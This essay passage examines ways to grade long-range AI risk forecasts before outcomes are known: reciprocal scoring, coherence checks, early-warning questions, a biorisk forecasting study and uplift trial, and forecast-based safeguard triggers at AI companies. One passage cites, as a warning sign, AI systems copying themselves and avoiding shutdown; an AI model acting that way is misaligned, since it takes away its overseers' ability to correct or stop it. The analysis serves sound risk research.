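When an outcome won't be known in time, forecasts can be judged against other people's forecasts instead. *Improving judgments of existential risk* made an early case for *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predict what other skilled forecasters will say, and the most accurate predictions win. Participants do best by thinking carefully if careful thought leads people towards the truth and there is no better way to guess the others' answers. In experiments on the effects of COVID-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

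The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, and the people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts. The latter is less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, but it comes from only five people.

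The superforecasters' better scores don't show that their lower figures are more accurate. As Hadshar explains, they scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. Now that the institute has published the medians, a participant in the next tournament could score well by repeating them without thinking about AI. The method is therefore a reasonable test of whether someone understands what other informed people believe, but a poor way to decide which group is right.

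### Coherence

Graders can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. Extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe, and the risk by 2100 can't be lower than the risk by 2050. The tournament's medians pass both tests. A stricter test uses conditional forecasts. For any warning event *C* and disaster *U*,

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

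so $P(U)$ can never be smaller than $P(C)\,P(U \mid C)$.

People easily give probabilities that contradict each other. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives the example of someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped hackers shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.001 gives one in 100,000, so the overall risk must be at least ten times the person's estimate. We can tell that at least one of the three numbers has to change without knowing the future.

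Another test is to ask a question in different formats, because the same belief should produce the same number in each. A reader of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, in the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in *x*") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but the institute hadn't tested them. Until somebody does, a user should treat a figure like 0.38 percent as partly a product of how the institute asked the question.

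Coherence tests can rule out a set of forecasts, but they can't show which of two coherent sets is more accurate. One person could put the risk at 0.01 percent and another at 20 percent, each with consistent conditional forecasts. Group medians can be incoherent even when every member's forecasts are coherent, so graders should run these tests on individuals.

### Early-warning questions

A third substitute is to look for questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's minds about the distant risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would most change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of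 the extinction risk.

A question's *value of information* is how much its answer is expected to shift the forecast. It depends on both how far each possible answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening would raise that estimate to 5.5 percent, and its absence would lower it to 0.5 percent. With squared error as the measure of uncertainty, learning whether the event happens would remove about 2.3 percent of the uncertainty on average. A second event would raise the estimate to 20 percent but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so learning whether it happens would remove less than 0.4 percent on average.

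Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best interview question overall, which removed 6.3 percent of the uncertainty, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The second best, at 3.6 percent, was whether by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life in some country, for example by preventing 5 percent of adults from voting in a national election. The best platform question removed only 0.3 percent. The exact ranking isn't reliable, because there were only eight raters and some of their forecasts were snap judgements. A warning from the top question would also come only after large-scale deaths, leaving little time to prevent worse.

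Even the best short-term questions may do little to resolve disagreements about long-term AI risk. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the gap.

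The two groups disagreed more about timing than about whether AI would end badly. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle this disagreement about timing.

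Graders can still use early-warning questions to check whether forecasters update as they said they would. A forecaster who said in 2023 that a certain finding would triple their estimate should triple it if researchers make that finding. A forecaster who explains away every warning has failed by their own standard, whatever the true risk is.

### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute applied this approach to a nearer-term risk. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

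Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. With that condition met, the experts' own answers implied a risk five times as high as their headline figure of 0.3 percent. A policymaker who read only the headline figure would have been using a forecast that the experts no longer had reason to believe.

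A later experiment pointed the other way. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and let about half of them use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result:

| Share completing all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
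|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

There were about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But it is strong evidence against the forecast of 27 percent. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the group with language models. When forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

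AI had passed the written test years early, yet the models of mid-2025 gave novices no measurable help with laboratory work. The usefulness of an early-warning question therefore depends on how closely the indicator is linked to the harm, and forecasters can be wrong about both. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent. Forecasters expected only 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, so repeating the trial would test these forecasts long before anyone could count epidemics.

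In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If such an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, these safeguards would prevent an average of $8.5 billion of damage a year, or $850 million if the experts' figures are ten times too high. A government could therefore adopt safeguards costing $100 million a year without deciding whether to trust the experts, but it would have to decide if they cost $5 billion a year.

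### Forecasts as policy triggers

AI companies already use forecasts in this way, to decide when to begin stricter safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research, which the company can reach through either observed or expected progress. In an amended filing to investors on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

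METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In that case, a trigger that waits for full automation would come too late. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

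METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. METR also concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

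The 1.9 figure doesn't by itself contradict the August report, because the two figures measure different things. If AI caused 60 percent of the extra speed, it made research about 1.5 times as fast, which is still less than double. METR had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data. But the difference shows how much a trigger depends on its definition. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, so a trigger based on their impressions would have gone off much earlier than one based on test scores.

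Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company's forecast gave some advance warning if Anthropic is right, but none if Cotra is. Outsiders can't tell which is right because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster.

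### Lead time, misses and false alarms

A trigger has to go off early enough for people to act. Suppose new safeguards take four months to install, and outsiders need another three to discover that a company's own assessment was too low, about the time between the August report and METR's correction. The forecast then has to extend seven months ahead, because a trigger based on observing the dangerous ability would leave those months unprotected. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured for time horizons, AI would be able to do tasks nearly four times as long by the end of that period.

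How early to act depends on the cost-loss ratio. If a month without protection does 19 times as much harm as a month of unnecessary protection, safeguards should be ready by the date when the chance that the dangerous ability has arrived reaches 5 percent. This trigger will usually be early, and a fair grader should expect that. For ten dangerous abilities, a rule that triggers safeguards only after an ability is observed might provide protection four months late every time, while a rule based on forecasts might provide it eight months early nine times and one month late once.

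| Harm from an unprotected month (an unnecessary month costs 1) | Waiting for observation | Relying on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 760 | 91 |
| 2 | 80 | 74 |

The two rules are nearly equal at the lower cost, but relying on forecasts is far better at the higher cost, even though nine of its ten alarms were early. Counting false alarms without considering their costs would make the better rule look like a failure.

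The ratio also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a false alarm would cost a company $100 million, and a miss would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $500 million. The company would save money by waiting until the probability reached about 17 percent, while the public would want it to act at about 1 percent. A company that sets its own trigger, makes its own forecast and grades the result has a reason to favor delay at every step, even if everyone involved is honest. It could reduce this bias by giving dated probabilities to an outside evaluator such as METR, which could publish them once the details no longer helped competitors. Graders could then check how much warning each forecast gave, without waiting until 2100.
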